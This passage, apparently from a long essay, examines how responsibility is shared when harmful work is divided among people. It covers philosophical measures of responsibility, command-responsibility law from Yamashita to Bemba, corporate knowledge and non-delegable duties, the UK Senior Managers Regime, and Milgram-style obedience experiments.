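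This works well for beans because we can count them. Pain is more difficult, as Derek Parfit showed with the Harmless Torturers. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. Each victim still gets a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but now no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

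Parfit gave two answers to this. One is that a person's pain can get worse without the person noticing. Suppose that no turn of the switch leaves a victim worse off than just before that turn. If we can chain these comparisons together, the victim is no worse off after a thousand turns than at the start, which is plainly false. So at least one turn must make the victim worse off, even if nobody can tell which.

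Someone who thinks pain is just what it feels like will object that two pains which feel the same cannot differ in how bad they are. They could refuse to link the comparisons, and say that the ends of a series can differ even if no two neighbours do, as with shades of paint that we cannot tell apart side by side.

The answer Parfit later preferred avoids this dispute. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes no harm by itself. This fits our judgment that all the torturers act wrongly. But a torturer might object that if he stayed at home while the other 999 went to work, no victim would feel any relief. Parfit's answer explains why the torturers should all stop, but less clearly why one of them should stop alone.

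Kutz could reply that each torturer is accountable because he intends to take part in torture. That is probably true of torturers, but other people do great harm together without any shared project. Critics of Kutz point to the trawler crews who fished for cod off Newfoundland until the stock collapsed. One boat fewer would not have saved the cod, and the crews were probably not trying to do anything together.

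Some small acts have a small chance of making a large difference. Lawford-Smith discusses shops that order more sweatshop clothing only after selling a certain number of items. If a shop orders another 100 T-shirts each time it sells 100, one purchase in every 100 triggers an order for 100 shirts and the other 99 trigger nothing. On average, each purchase causes the shop to order one shirt. Lawford-Smith thinks that whether a purchase is wrong depends on how likely it is to contribute to an order and how bad the results would be.

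### Whether responsibility has a fixed total

A torturer who accepts all this might still claim to be responsible for only a thousandth of the suffering. Shirley Jackson's 300 villagers could make a similar claim about the stoning. Kaiserman calls this the "pie fallacy", the assumption that every outcome comes with a fixed amount of responsibility, so that each person's slice gets smaller as more people join in. Kaiserman argues that how responsible someone is depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them.

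In one of the three murders Kaiserman compares, an assassin shoots a man dead. In another, a second assassin fires at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed the man. The first assassin's aim, knowledge and bullet are the same in both cases, so Kaiserman concludes that the first assassin is exactly as responsible in the second case as in the first. If responsibility were a fixed amount to be divided, adding the second assassin would have reduced the first assassin's share.

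In the third murder, the victim is unusually tough and it takes both bullets to kill him. Kaiserman thinks each assassin is less responsible than a lone killer would be, because each shot only helped to cause the death. But this is not because the other assassin takes some of the responsibility. The first assassin would be just as responsible if the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by itself.

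The poisoning of the river resembles the third murder, since it took both the solvent and the idle unit. On Kaiserman's view, A might then be only partly responsible for the harm, and would be equally responsible if a storm rather than B had switched off the unit. But Kaiserman distinguishes responsibility for an outcome from blame. If A knew that the unit was off, A would hardly be less to blame because somebody else had switched it off. Lepora and Goodin's précis *On complicity and compromise* (2017) takes the stricter view that when people do wrong together, each is fully responsible for the outcome.

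### Counting the changes

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a way to measure degrees of responsibility. In their account, an act can be a cause even if it was not decisive, provided that it would have been decisive had some other things been different. The person's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. If the act was not a cause, the degree is zero.

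Suppose that eleven people vote and a candidate wins 11–0. No single vote was decisive, but if five of the voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could then have changed the outcome. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote in the majority is decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1 for those six voters. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0, because they did not help cause the victory.

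At the plant, any one of three changes would have been enough to keep the river clean: A not draining the solvent, B not switching off the unit, or P scheduling the jobs for different nights and A and B following that schedule.

| Case | *k* | Degree of responsibility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 5 | 1/6 for each of the 11 voters | 11/6 |
| 6–5 vote | 0 | 1 for each of the 6 majority voters | 6 |
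| The poisoned river | 0 | 1 each for A, B and P | 3 |

The totals vary, but all are greater than one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which presents Halpern's later version of the measure, warns that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities.

Kaiserman nevertheless accuses Chockler and Halpern of the pie fallacy, because their measure gives a lower score to someone whose act was not needed. If either of two assassins' bullets would have killed the man, each assassin gets 1/2, and if it took both bullets, each gets 1. Kaiserman ranks the two murders the other way round. The accusation is not quite fair, since the measure does not divide a fixed total, but the measure does have the result that Kaiserman dislikes. If a second worker had also drained solvent that night, and either load was enough to poison the river, A's score would fall from 1 to 1/2 even though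 A did the same thing with the same knowledge. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name, and the result is unobjectionable under that name.

### Dividing the bill

Compensation has a fixed total, so somebody has to decide who pays how much. If the poisoned water costs a fish farmer $90,000, and A, B and P each pay for the whole loss, the farmer gets $270,000. But the farmer can blame P fully without blaming A any less.

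The degrees of responsibility can't be used as shares, because each person has a degree of 1 and would owe the full payment. Chockler and Halpern also mention the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that divides a fixed total. When a result needs all three people, the formula gives each of them a third, or $30,000 here. But it would be harsh to charge A and B as much as P if they had no way of knowing about the clash, so a fair division would also have to consider fault.

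The person who suffers a loss may be able to collect before it is divided fairly among those who caused it. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment. Under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy is broke. Billy's lack of money doesn't make Suzy twice as much to blame.

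### What the measure leaves out

A person's degree of responsibility doesn't depend on whether they knew what they were doing. Chockler and Halpern therefore add a separate degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected their act to have, given what they believed beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the other nine have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one-in-ten chance of being the killer, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

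If A thought there was one chance in a thousand that the unit was off, A's degree of blame is 1/1,000. Blame can also be calculated from what A should have believed. If a red lamp was on, A should have been nearly certain that the unit was off, so the degree of blame is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor who kills a patient with a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know of the danger, the degree of blame is zero, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read about the drug and checked the patient's blood pressure.

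The measure does not distinguish large contributions from small ones when both are decisive. Suppose a porch can hold up to 999 pounds, and it collapses after one person leaves 900 pounds of garbage on it and another adds 100. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of responsibility of 1/2. This looks like a slip, because the porch would have held if either person had stayed away, so by their own definition both should get 1. They suggest giving more weight to the larger load, but that would not help here, because the weights affect the score only when something else must change before an act is decisive.

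Chockler and Halpern's definitions also don't account for intention. A P who wants to poison the river has the same degree of responsibility as a P who suspects that the jobs clash but does not care. If both are equally sure of the clash, they also have the same degree of blame. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they left out intentions and the alternatives people had, and that moral judgments need both.

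Authority doesn't affect the score either. P gave A and B their instructions and each followed them, but all three score 1. The foreman who read out the schedule also scores 1 if keeping quiet would have prevented the clash.

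## How the law treats those who plan, command and manage

Courts have to convict or acquit, or decide who pays, so they must determine who answers for a divided task. Legal systems have developed several rules for the people and organisations that direct the work. These rules cannot settle who is morally responsible, since the law can impose a penalty without blame. But lawmakers and judges have had to choose between the same arguments about planners and executors.

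### Commanders who fail to act

Armies divide work more than most organisations do, but the division does not reduce a superior's responsibility. In *The Officer at Work*, a chapter of a handbook for American officers, Swain and Pierce (2017) explain that subordinate commanders receive their own authority and responsibilities, while the superior remains fully responsible for the whole force. This is true even under "mission command", where the superior sets the goal and leaves the method to subordinates. However, this is a professional standard, and a criminal court needs more than that to punish a commander for what the troops did.

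The modern law begins with the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. The charge, reproduced in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *United States, In re Yamashita*, accused him of failing in a commander's duty to control his troops, "permitting them to commit brutal atrocities", but not of ordering any. A commission of five American officers sentenced him to death on 7 December 1945. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene in February 1946, holding that the law of war requires commanders to do what is in their power to control their troops. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, pointing out that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and were now condemning him for losing control. The International Crimes Database's *Yamashita v. Styer* dates his execution to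 23 February 1946.

Lawyers usually take the Yamashita case to mean that commanders are liable for crimes they knew about or should have known about. Smidt (2000), in *Yamashita, Medina, and Beyond*, thinks there was overwhelming circumstantial evidence that Yamashita did know, because the atrocities were widespread and went on for months. If he did, the case is a weaker precedent for punishing a commander who didn't know of the crimes than lawyers usually assume.

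An American court-martial used a narrower rule when it tried Captain Ernest Medina in 1971. On 16 March 1968, soldiers under his command had killed at least 150 villagers, and perhaps more than 400, at My Lai in Vietnam. Medina had briefed them the day before. According to the ICRC, intelligence reports indicated that all civilians would be away, and witnesses later disagreed about what Medina had told the company to destroy. Medina testified that he had ordered them to burn the huts, kill the livestock, close the wells and destroy the crops. The prosecution argued that he knew about the killing while it was going on and could have stopped it with a radio call.

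The judge, Kenneth Howard, told the jury that the law required "actual knowledge plus a wrongful failure to act". To convict Medina of manslaughter for the deaths his men caused, they had to find that:

1. At least 100 Vietnamese people were dead.
2. They died because Medina failed to control his men after learning that they were killing noncombatants.
3. This failure was culpable negligence.
4. The killings were unlawful.

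The US Army's field manual also covered commanders who should have known. But Howard was applying the ordinary military code, which makes people guilty of someone else's crime only if they take part in it. On Howard's reasoning, a commander who knows and does nothing takes part by encouraging the troops, which a commander who doesn't know cannot do. Smidt reports an objection from a Professor Clark that the charge was only manslaughter, which a negligent commander can commit without knowing what the soldiers are doing. Smidt replies that the commander would still not be guilty of the soldiers' crime, which was murder. Stringer's case also raised the question of whether a person behind a killing answers for the death or only for their own part in it.

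The jury acquitted Medina. Smidt doubts that a "should have known" instruction would have changed the verdict, because the killings took place within a few hours in one place, which meant there were no earlier reports to alert Medina.

Lieutenant General William Peers, who led the army's investigation, found failures at every level from squad leaders to the division's command group, starting with the planning. The army charged 25 men over the massacre and its cover-up, but convicted only Lieutenant William Calley, for killing at least 22 people. No court held anyone responsible for most of the deaths. This doesn't refute the coverage claim, since Peers had little trouble finding people to blame, but it shows that convictions can leave most of the harm unaccounted for.

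### Article 28

The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains the best-known version of the rule. Under Article 28, as set out in Public.Law's *Rome Statute* and Case Matrix Network's *Command responsibility*, a military commander is guilty if:

1. Forces committed a crime that the court can try.
2. The accused was their commander, or effectively acted as one.
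3. The accused had effective control over them.
4. The crime resulted from a failure to exercise that control properly.
5. The accused knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crime or about to.
6. The accused did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.

Civilian superiors, such as ministers and company directors, face a more lenient test of knowledge than military officers. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, as quoted in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. A civilian who carelessly never asked for reports might escape liability where an officer would not.

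The third element matters most for planners. Article 28 depends on control over people, so it does not cover a staff officer who drafts a disastrous plan but commands nobody. If P could write the schedule but had no power to give A and B orders or stop their work, a rule like this would apply to the manager above all three but not to P.

Command responsibility is hard to reconcile with the division claim. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, quoted by the ICRC, provides that a subordinate's breach "does not absolve his superiors" if they knew of it or had information from which they should have known. Superiors can therefore still be responsible after the soldier who fired has been identified. The rule fits the bearer claim well, since the ICC can try only human beings. The Nuremberg judges said in 1946 that crimes against international law "are committed by men, not by abstract entities",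 which is close to Lewis's view of groups. But Article 28 does not guarantee the coverage claim, because every superior in a chain may have had good reason not to know of the breach.

### What a distant commander has to do

Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement, the MLC. In October 2002 he sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic to support its president, Ange-Félix Patassé, and some of the soldiers murdered, raped and looted. Trial judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) convicted Bemba as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two (ICC, *Non-authoritative summary of appeal judgment*, 2018).

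The dispute was about the sixth element. Bemba had set up inquiries, visited the country, made a speech to his troops, and written to the United Nations representative there and to a human rights organisation. An MLC court-martial had tried a lieutenant and several others. The trial judges thought these measures were limited "in mandate, execution, and/or results", and believed he mainly wanted to protect the MLC's image.

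The majority on appeal thought this standard too strict. Commanders need not take every conceivable measure, and may choose the one that least disrupts their operations if they can reasonably expect it to work. Judges must identify a specific step that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken at the time, rather than use hindsight to list things a commander might have done. The accused does not have to prove that the steps taken were enough. The majority also held that a wish to protect an army's reputation does not make a measure inadequate.

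One part of the judgment would apply to any planner who delegates checking. A commander who sets up an independent inquiry must leave it free to do its work, so its defects are not automatically the commander's fault. The majority asked whether the defects were serious, known to the commander, correctable, and within the commander's authority to correct. By this standard, if P asked the foreman to compare the two lines of the schedule, P would answer for the foreman's carelessness only if P knew of it and could do something about it.

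The majority's reasoning about numbers is less convincing. It excluded many of the crimes because prosecutors had added them to the case too late, which left one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging. The majority argued that measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might still have been adequate for 20. But what Bemba should have done depended on what he was hearing in 2002, not on how many crimes prosecutors could prove years later. In the majority's defence, much of the evidence that the crimes were more widespread was anonymous hearsay in press reports.

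Distance was the most disputed point. The majority said the trial judges had not fully appreciated how hard it was for a "remote commander" to investigate crimes in a foreign country. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command responsibility* replies that the trial judges had considered Bemba's location several times, and that the majority did not clearly justify its criticism. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* argues that the words "all" and "necessary" should set a high standard, and that the majority "placed the bar quite low". I find the critics more persuasive. Distance made it harder for Bemba to question witnesses, but it did not stop him from ordering the troops home, which the trial judges found he eventually did.

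Bemba's acquittal is compatible with the coverage claim, because the soldiers who committed the crimes were guilty whether or not anyone caught them. But it shows that a planner can satisfy the law and still leave the victims with nobody on trial.

### Committing a crime through other people

Prosecutors had at first accused Bemba, as an alternative, of committing the crimes jointly with Patassé under Article 25(3)(a), but he stood trial only as a commander. Article 25(3)(a) covers anyone who commits a crime alone, jointly with another person, or through another person, whether or not the other person is also guilty. Someone convicted under it is a principal, just like the person who pulled the trigger. A commander convicted under Article 28 failed to stop a crime and may not have wanted to take part in it.

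| Rule | What the superior did | What the superior knew or intended |
|---|---|---|
| Crime through another person, Article 25(3)(a) | Used others to carry out the crime | Intended it |
| Howard's instructions in the Medina case | Failed to control the troops | Knew they were killing |
| Article 28, military commanders | Failed to take necessary and reasonable measures | Knew, or should have known |
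| Article 28, civilian superiors | Failed to take necessary and reasonable measures | Knew, or consciously disregarded clear information |

The simplest case of committing a crime through another person is when the planner deceives the people who carry out the plan. If P plans to poison the river and tells A and B nothing, P uses them much as a murderer uses a nurse who does not know that the syringe contains poison. Lawyers call A and B innocent agents. If A knows everything and goes ahead freely, it is harder to say that P commits the crime through A. Many legal systems would then treat A as the principal and P only as the instigator.

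That description seemed wrong for Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps. The people who did the killing there knew what they were doing. The judges who convicted Eichmann in Jerusalem in 1961 observed that, in crimes on this scale, responsibility generally increases with distance from the person who holds the weapon. In 1963 the German criminal lawyer Claus Roxin, with this case in view, published a theory of how a person can control a crime through an organisation:

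1. The person behind the crime can give orders within a hierarchical organisation.
2. The organisation operates outside the law, at least where these crimes are concerned.
3. Its executors are interchangeable, so if one refuses, another will do the job.
4. The person giving the order can therefore rely on the result without deceiving or threatening anyone, or even knowing who will carry it out.
5. So that person controls the crime and commits it, as does the executor.

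In the third step, Roxin, like Thompson, rejects the executor's familiar excuse that someone else would have done it. He also argues that the superior's power comes from having substitutes for the executor.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice used the theory in 1994 against members of East Germany's National Defence Council, over the killing of people who tried to cross the border. ICC judges adopted a version of it in 2008, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga. In 2014, however, the trial judges found that Katanga did not have this kind of control over the militia, and convicted him as an accessory.

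Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert objected in 2012 that the Rome Statute refers to committing a crime through another person, not through an organisation. On this view, Roxin's theory also fails to account for the executors as people. It can be hard to tell whether the executors were interchangeable. A guard may be easy to replace, but a superior who depends on the only engineer who understands the gas supply has less control than the theory requires.

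Planners who cannot give orders may still be guilty of committing a crime jointly. The ICC, following another part of Roxin's work, has asked whether the accused shared a common plan and made an essential contribution to it. The staff officer who escapes Article 28 could meet that test by knowingly drafting a plan for a massacre. Both forms of liability support the bearer claim, since each holds an individual liable, and both contradict the division claim. Neither supports the coverage claim when nobody intended the harm, as when P is merely careless.

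### The executor's orders

If the superior is a principal, the executor may hope to be only an instrument. The law rarely allows this. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order excuses an executor only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The executor had a legal duty to obey.
2. The executor did not know that the order was unlawful.
3. The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so in practice the defence of following orders is open only to people accused of war crimes. This limited defence is still more generous than the rule at Nuremberg, where orders could reduce a sentence but not excuse the crime.

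Calley relied on Medina's orders, but he had also given orders himself. One of his soldiers, Paul Meadlo, testified that Calley had told him to kill a group of villagers. The jury instructions collected by Famous Trials allowed the jury to hold Calley responsible for deaths caused by what he said to Meadlo, by his own shooting, or by both. Calley was carrying out Medina's plan and commanding Meadlo on the same morning, and the court judged him in both roles.

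In *United States v. Calley*, the judges of the United States Court of Military Appeals disagreed about how obvious an order's illegality must be before obeying it is no excuse. The military manual quoted in the decision allowed soldiers to infer that an order to perform a military duty was legal. The trial judge had told the jury that an order was no excuse if Calley knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The court upheld the conviction, but a dissenting judge wanted to excuse obedience unless almost every member of the armed forces would have recognised the illegality immediately, and the accused should have recognised it too, given his age, intelligence, experience and training. The dissenter did not assume that Calley would fail even this more lenient test, because that was for a jury to decide.

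In the original version of the river case, A needs no defence of superior orders, because draining a tank is a lawful thing to order and A's mistake was about whether the unit was running, not about the law. Article 33 matters for executors who know what they are doing but think their superior is entitled to order it. It prevents the order from shifting all the accountability to the superior, while Article 28 prevents all of it from falling on the subordinate who carries the order out. Article 33 can also leave nobody to convict if an order is unlawful, but not obviously so, and both the officer who gave it and the soldier who obeyed it reasonably thought it lawful.

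### What a company knows

Companies can be defendants too. Under American federal law, a company is usually guilty of a crime if an employee committed it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This rule still requires one guilty employee, so it is hard to apply when each employee knew only part of what was going on.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank had to report any cash withdrawal above that amount but had not reported these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of them. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. The appeal court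 agreed with the instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into compartments and should not escape liability by doing so.

The instruction combines individuals' knowledge roughly as Pettit's committee combines votes. At the plant, A knew that solvent would flow into the unit on Tuesday night, and B knew that the unit would be off then. With their knowledge combined, the company knew that untreated solvent would reach the river.

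The objection is that if nobody knew both A's fact and B's, combining them invents a guilty mind, and doing so would make almost any large company guilty of almost any mistake. A federal appeals court in Washington raised a similar objection in 2010, in a case about false claims for government money against Science Applications International Corporation. It refused to let a jury find that the company had acted knowingly by combining pieces of innocent knowledge from different employees. Even in the Bank of New England case, combined knowledge was not enough. The bank also had to have broken the law wilfully, and the appeal court pointed to evidence that some employees knew a report was necessary and that the bank was indifferent to its duty.

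The doctrine makes most sense where a company has a duty to bring together what its employees know. A bank that must report large withdrawals has to make sure that the people who see them know the rule. If it doesn't, its fault is bad organisation, the kind of fault planners commit, and "collective knowledge" is a misleading name for it. Courts that use the doctrine reject the bearer claim, at least for legal purposes, because they treat the company as the guilty party. They also show some doubt about the coverage claim, since they would have little need to add up what employees knew if one employee always knew enough to be guilty.

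### Duties that cannot be delegated

The law of compensation starts from something like the division claim. If you hire a competent independent contractor who carelessly injures a passer-by, the contractor normally pays and you do not. English law makes exceptions for "non-delegable" duties, where someone can give the work to another person but still has to pay if that person does it carelessly.

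In *Wilsons & Clyde Coal v English* (1937), a miner was leaving a Scottish pit at the end of the day shift when somebody started the haulage machinery, which crushed him. Running the haulage was dangerous only because the men were walking out at the same time. The company argued that it had left the running of the mine to a qualified manager, as the law required. The House of Lords held that the company had a duty to provide a safe system of work and kept that duty no matter who organised the work. The same reasoning would make the owner of the chemical plant liable if P's schedule had injured A.

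The Supreme Court set out a more general test in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), after a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. Roughly, the duty cannot be delegated when:

1. The victim is especially vulnerable or dependent, like a pupil, a patient or a prisoner.
2. The victim was already in the defendant's care.
3. The victim had no control over how the defendant met its obligations.
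4. The defendant gave a contractor part of that caring role, including control over the victim.
5. The contractor was negligent in doing that very job.

This is stricter than the rule in Bemba's appeal. Bemba had to take reasonable steps, and could do so by delegating a job to others and leaving them to do it. A school has to make sure somebody takes reasonable care of its pupils, so choosing a good contractor is not enough. The difference is easier to accept because the school only has to pay damages, whereas Bemba faced prison.

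Non-delegable duties directly contradict the division claim, since the swimming teacher had the task and the school is still legally responsible for it. They have little bearing on the other two claims, because a council can owe such a duty without being morally to blame for anything.

### Naming the managers in advance

After the financial crisis of 2008, British regulators found it hard to hold senior bankers to account, because responsibility for most decisions was spread over committees. The Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, tries to settle who answers for what before anything goes wrong. Firms must get a regulator's approval for the people in their most senior roles and record what each is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule, regulators can penalise a senior manager if:

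1. The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
2. The manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

The regulator has to show that the steps were inadequate, as the prosecution had to in Bemba's case. An earlier proposal would have presumed senior managers guilty unless they proved otherwise, but the government dropped it before the regime began.

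This rule is the closest to the division claim, because it lists responsibilities and assigns each to a named person. But the people named are those who organise and supervise, not those who carry out the steps, so the planner's task is itself a listed responsibility. The regime also conflicts with the bearer claim, since regulators can fine the firm as well.

Regulators have published few penalties against senior managers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. A later case is more relevant to divided work. The bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them could not use their accounts. A contractor had done the work, using many suppliers of its own. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, and the following year fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620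 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the contractor properly. The small number of fines does not show whether the regime works, because managers may have become more careful or cases may be too hard to prove.

HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (April 2026) repeats the government and regulators' shared aim of halving the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability "robust". The government plans to let firms appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for approval, and to move the detailed rules on recording responsibilities from legislation to the regulators' rulebooks. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warn that notification could let unsuitable people through.

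Firms must also certify every year that staff below senior manager level who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that on 22 October regulators opened consultations on removing this requirement, and that one regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, expects the changes to save firms £229.9 million a year. Several respondents had told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality. A small minority disagreed, saying that certification made people below the top feel individually accountable too.

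Most respondents wanted regulators to have more freedom to reduce the number of senior roles, and the government concluded that regulators already had the power to do so. Some respondents warned that cutting too many roles could leave risks that nobody was responsible for, especially in complex or cross-border firms, or overload the remaining managers.

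## What experiments show about people in a chain of command

Dividing a harmful task can make it hard to say who is to blame. It may also make people more willing to do their part, because each feels less responsible when others are involved. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It differs from the diffusion that Naumov and Tao study, in which several people really are responsible for one outcome. In many experiments on chains of command, researchers ask volunteers to give someone electric shocks or to help somebody else give them.

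### Reading the words while someone else presses the switch

In 1961 and 1962 the psychologist Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale. Each volunteer played a "teacher" and was told to give a "learner" in another room a stronger shock after every mistake, in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks. When a volunteer hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue. In the first version he reported (*Behavioral Study of Obedience*, 1963), 26 of 40 volunteers went to 450 volts. In the next, the learner cried out in pain and demanded to be released, and 25 of 40 still went to 450 volts.

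Milgram later split the teacher's job in two. The volunteer only read out the test words, and an actor posing as another volunteer pressed the switches. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), a reanalysis of 21 of Milgram's variants, reports that 37 of 40 volunteers carried on to the end. In another variant, the volunteers pressed the switches themselves but could choose any voltage.

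| Who chose the voltage | Who pressed the switch | Volunteers who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer | The volunteer | 1 of 40 |
| The experimenter | The volunteer | 25 of 40 |
| The experimenter | Another apparent volunteer | 37 of 40 |

The volunteers in the last row resemble an A who knows that the treatment unit is off. Reading words aloud is as harmless in itself as opening a valve, but the volunteers could hear what they were contributing to.

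Haslam and colleagues estimate that having someone else press the switch raised the odds that a volunteer would continue about ninefold, after allowing for other differences between the variants. But only one group of 40 people was tested this way, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5 to 34. Those volunteers also sat with an apparently ordinary person who was willing to give the shocks, which may itself have influenced them. When volunteers pressed the switches themselves while two actors urged them on, 29 of 40 continued to the end. The actor's example may therefore explain some, but probably not all, of the rise from 25 to 37.

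### Passing the order on

In 1974 the psychologists Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann ran an Australian version with a longer chain. The experimenter's order went to a "transmitter", who passed it to an "executant", who gave the shock. A volunteer played one of these roles and an actor played the other. About 54% of the transmitters continued to the end, but only 28% of the executants did.

In *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, a review of the research, Blass (1999) reports that 40% of the 25 male executants and 16% of the 25 female executants obeyed fully. The overall rate of 28% was the lowest Blass found for any standard version of the experiment, so the gap between the two roles may be partly due to unusually reluctant executants. The executants also took their orders from someone who seemed to be a fellow volunteer, whereas the transmitters took theirs from the experimenter. It may be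 easier to refuse a fellow volunteer than a scientist, whatever one's place in the chain.

Blass also describes an unpublished 1982 experiment in which a researcher named Shelton asked volunteers to supervise a teacher who was giving shocks to a learner. The volunteers had first read a detailed account of Milgram's work and answered questions about it. They knew that the learner was acting, but not that the teacher was too. As the voltage rose, the teacher cursed, complained of stomach pains, came close to tears and begged to stop. Of the 24 volunteers, 22 ordered the teacher to continue to 450 volts.

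The volunteers had just read about an experimenter who did the same thing, and apparently did not recognise themselves. However, Shelton's experiment was small, and because the volunteers were following instructions as well as giving them, it is better evidence about people in the middle of a chain than about anyone who starts one.

### What Milgram's volunteers thought they were doing

Milgram's own explanation was that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they feel responsible to the person giving the orders but not for what the orders make them do. A volunteer called Fred Prozi in Milgram's *The Perils of Obedience* seems to fit this well. After giving 180 volts, Prozi refused to take responsibility and asked who would take it if anything happened to the learner. The experimenter said that he would, and Prozi went on. At 375 volts, Prozi feared that something had happened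 to the learner, who had stopped answering. He soon asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter again said yes, and Prozi continued to 450 volts.

Gretchen Brandt, a medical technician, also worried about being responsible, but she stopped at 210 volts because of it. In the exchange that Milgram prints, nobody had offered to take the responsibility from her, though two people are too few to show whether the offer made the difference.

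In Scientific American's *Culture of Shock*, the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam reject the agentic state because it does not explain why obedience varied so much between variants of the experiment. Films of the experiments also show volunteers arguing with the experimenter and agonising over what to do, which suggests that they still felt responsible. Reicher and Haslam think that volunteers continued because they identified with the experimenter and wanted to help science. In support, *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012) finds that more volunteers obeyed in the variants that encouraged them to identify with the experimenter rather than the learner.

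Reicher and Haslam also cite a partial replication by Jerry Burger. The experimenter had four set phrases for volunteers who hesitated, and only the last, "you have no other choice, you must go on", was a direct order. Every time the experimenter used it, the volunteer refused. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because volunteers heard the order only after resisting the other three phrases.

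An executor in the agentic state leaves the moral question to somebody else. If Reicher and Haslam are right, the executor has instead chosen whose project to serve, which is close to the participatory intention on which Kutz bases accountability.

Researchers also disagree about whether the volunteers expected to hurt anyone. The experimenter told them that the shocks might be painful but were not dangerous, and the psychologist Don Mixon argued that most people would trust a scientist who said so. Mixon asked outsiders to predict, from a description of the experiment, what volunteers would do. None of the outsiders expected complete obedience when the description made the danger to the learner clear, but 90% did when it played the danger down.

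In a reply that Blass quotes, V. Lee Hamilton accepted that the volunteers may have had such trust but pointed out that they still gave the shocks. Hamilton compared them to employees who make an unsafe product because they cannot believe the company would endanger its customers. If Mixon is right, the experiments may be a poor model of soldiers who shoot civilians but a better one of ordinary divided work, where people often assume that someone else has checked.

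Historians have found problems with how Milgram ran his experiments. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond the four set phrases, and many volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. If doubt was more common in some variants than in others, it could have produced some of the differences between them. Haslam and colleagues had no measure of doubt. A volunteer who suspected a trick might have found it easier to read words than to press a switch, or might not have cared which job they did.

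The basic result has nevertheless persisted. Blass found no trend in obedience across studies published between 1963 and 1985, although the rates ranged from 28% to 91%. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 volunteers in one condition went up to 150 volts. The machine had only ten switches, so the study does not show how many would have gone to 450 volts.

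### How responsible people feel

Milgram measured what people did, but only guessed at how responsible they felt. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues asked their volunteers directly in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022). The volunteers came in pairs and took turns giving orders and being the victim, who received real, mildly painful shocks. As commanders, they decided on each of 60 turns whether to order a shock, and earned five cents for every shock the victim received. As intermediaries, they passed on the experimenter's decision. A third person then pressed the button, except in some of the commanders' turns, when a simple robot pressed it.

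Caspar and colleagues ran the experiment once in a brain scanner and once while recording electrical activity from the scalp. After each condition, volunteers rated from 0% to 100% how responsible they felt for the results of their orders.

| Role | Average rating in the scanner study | Average rating in the scalp-recording study |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of a robot | 82% | 86% |
| Commander of a person | 81% | 76% |
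| Intermediary | 56% | 56% |

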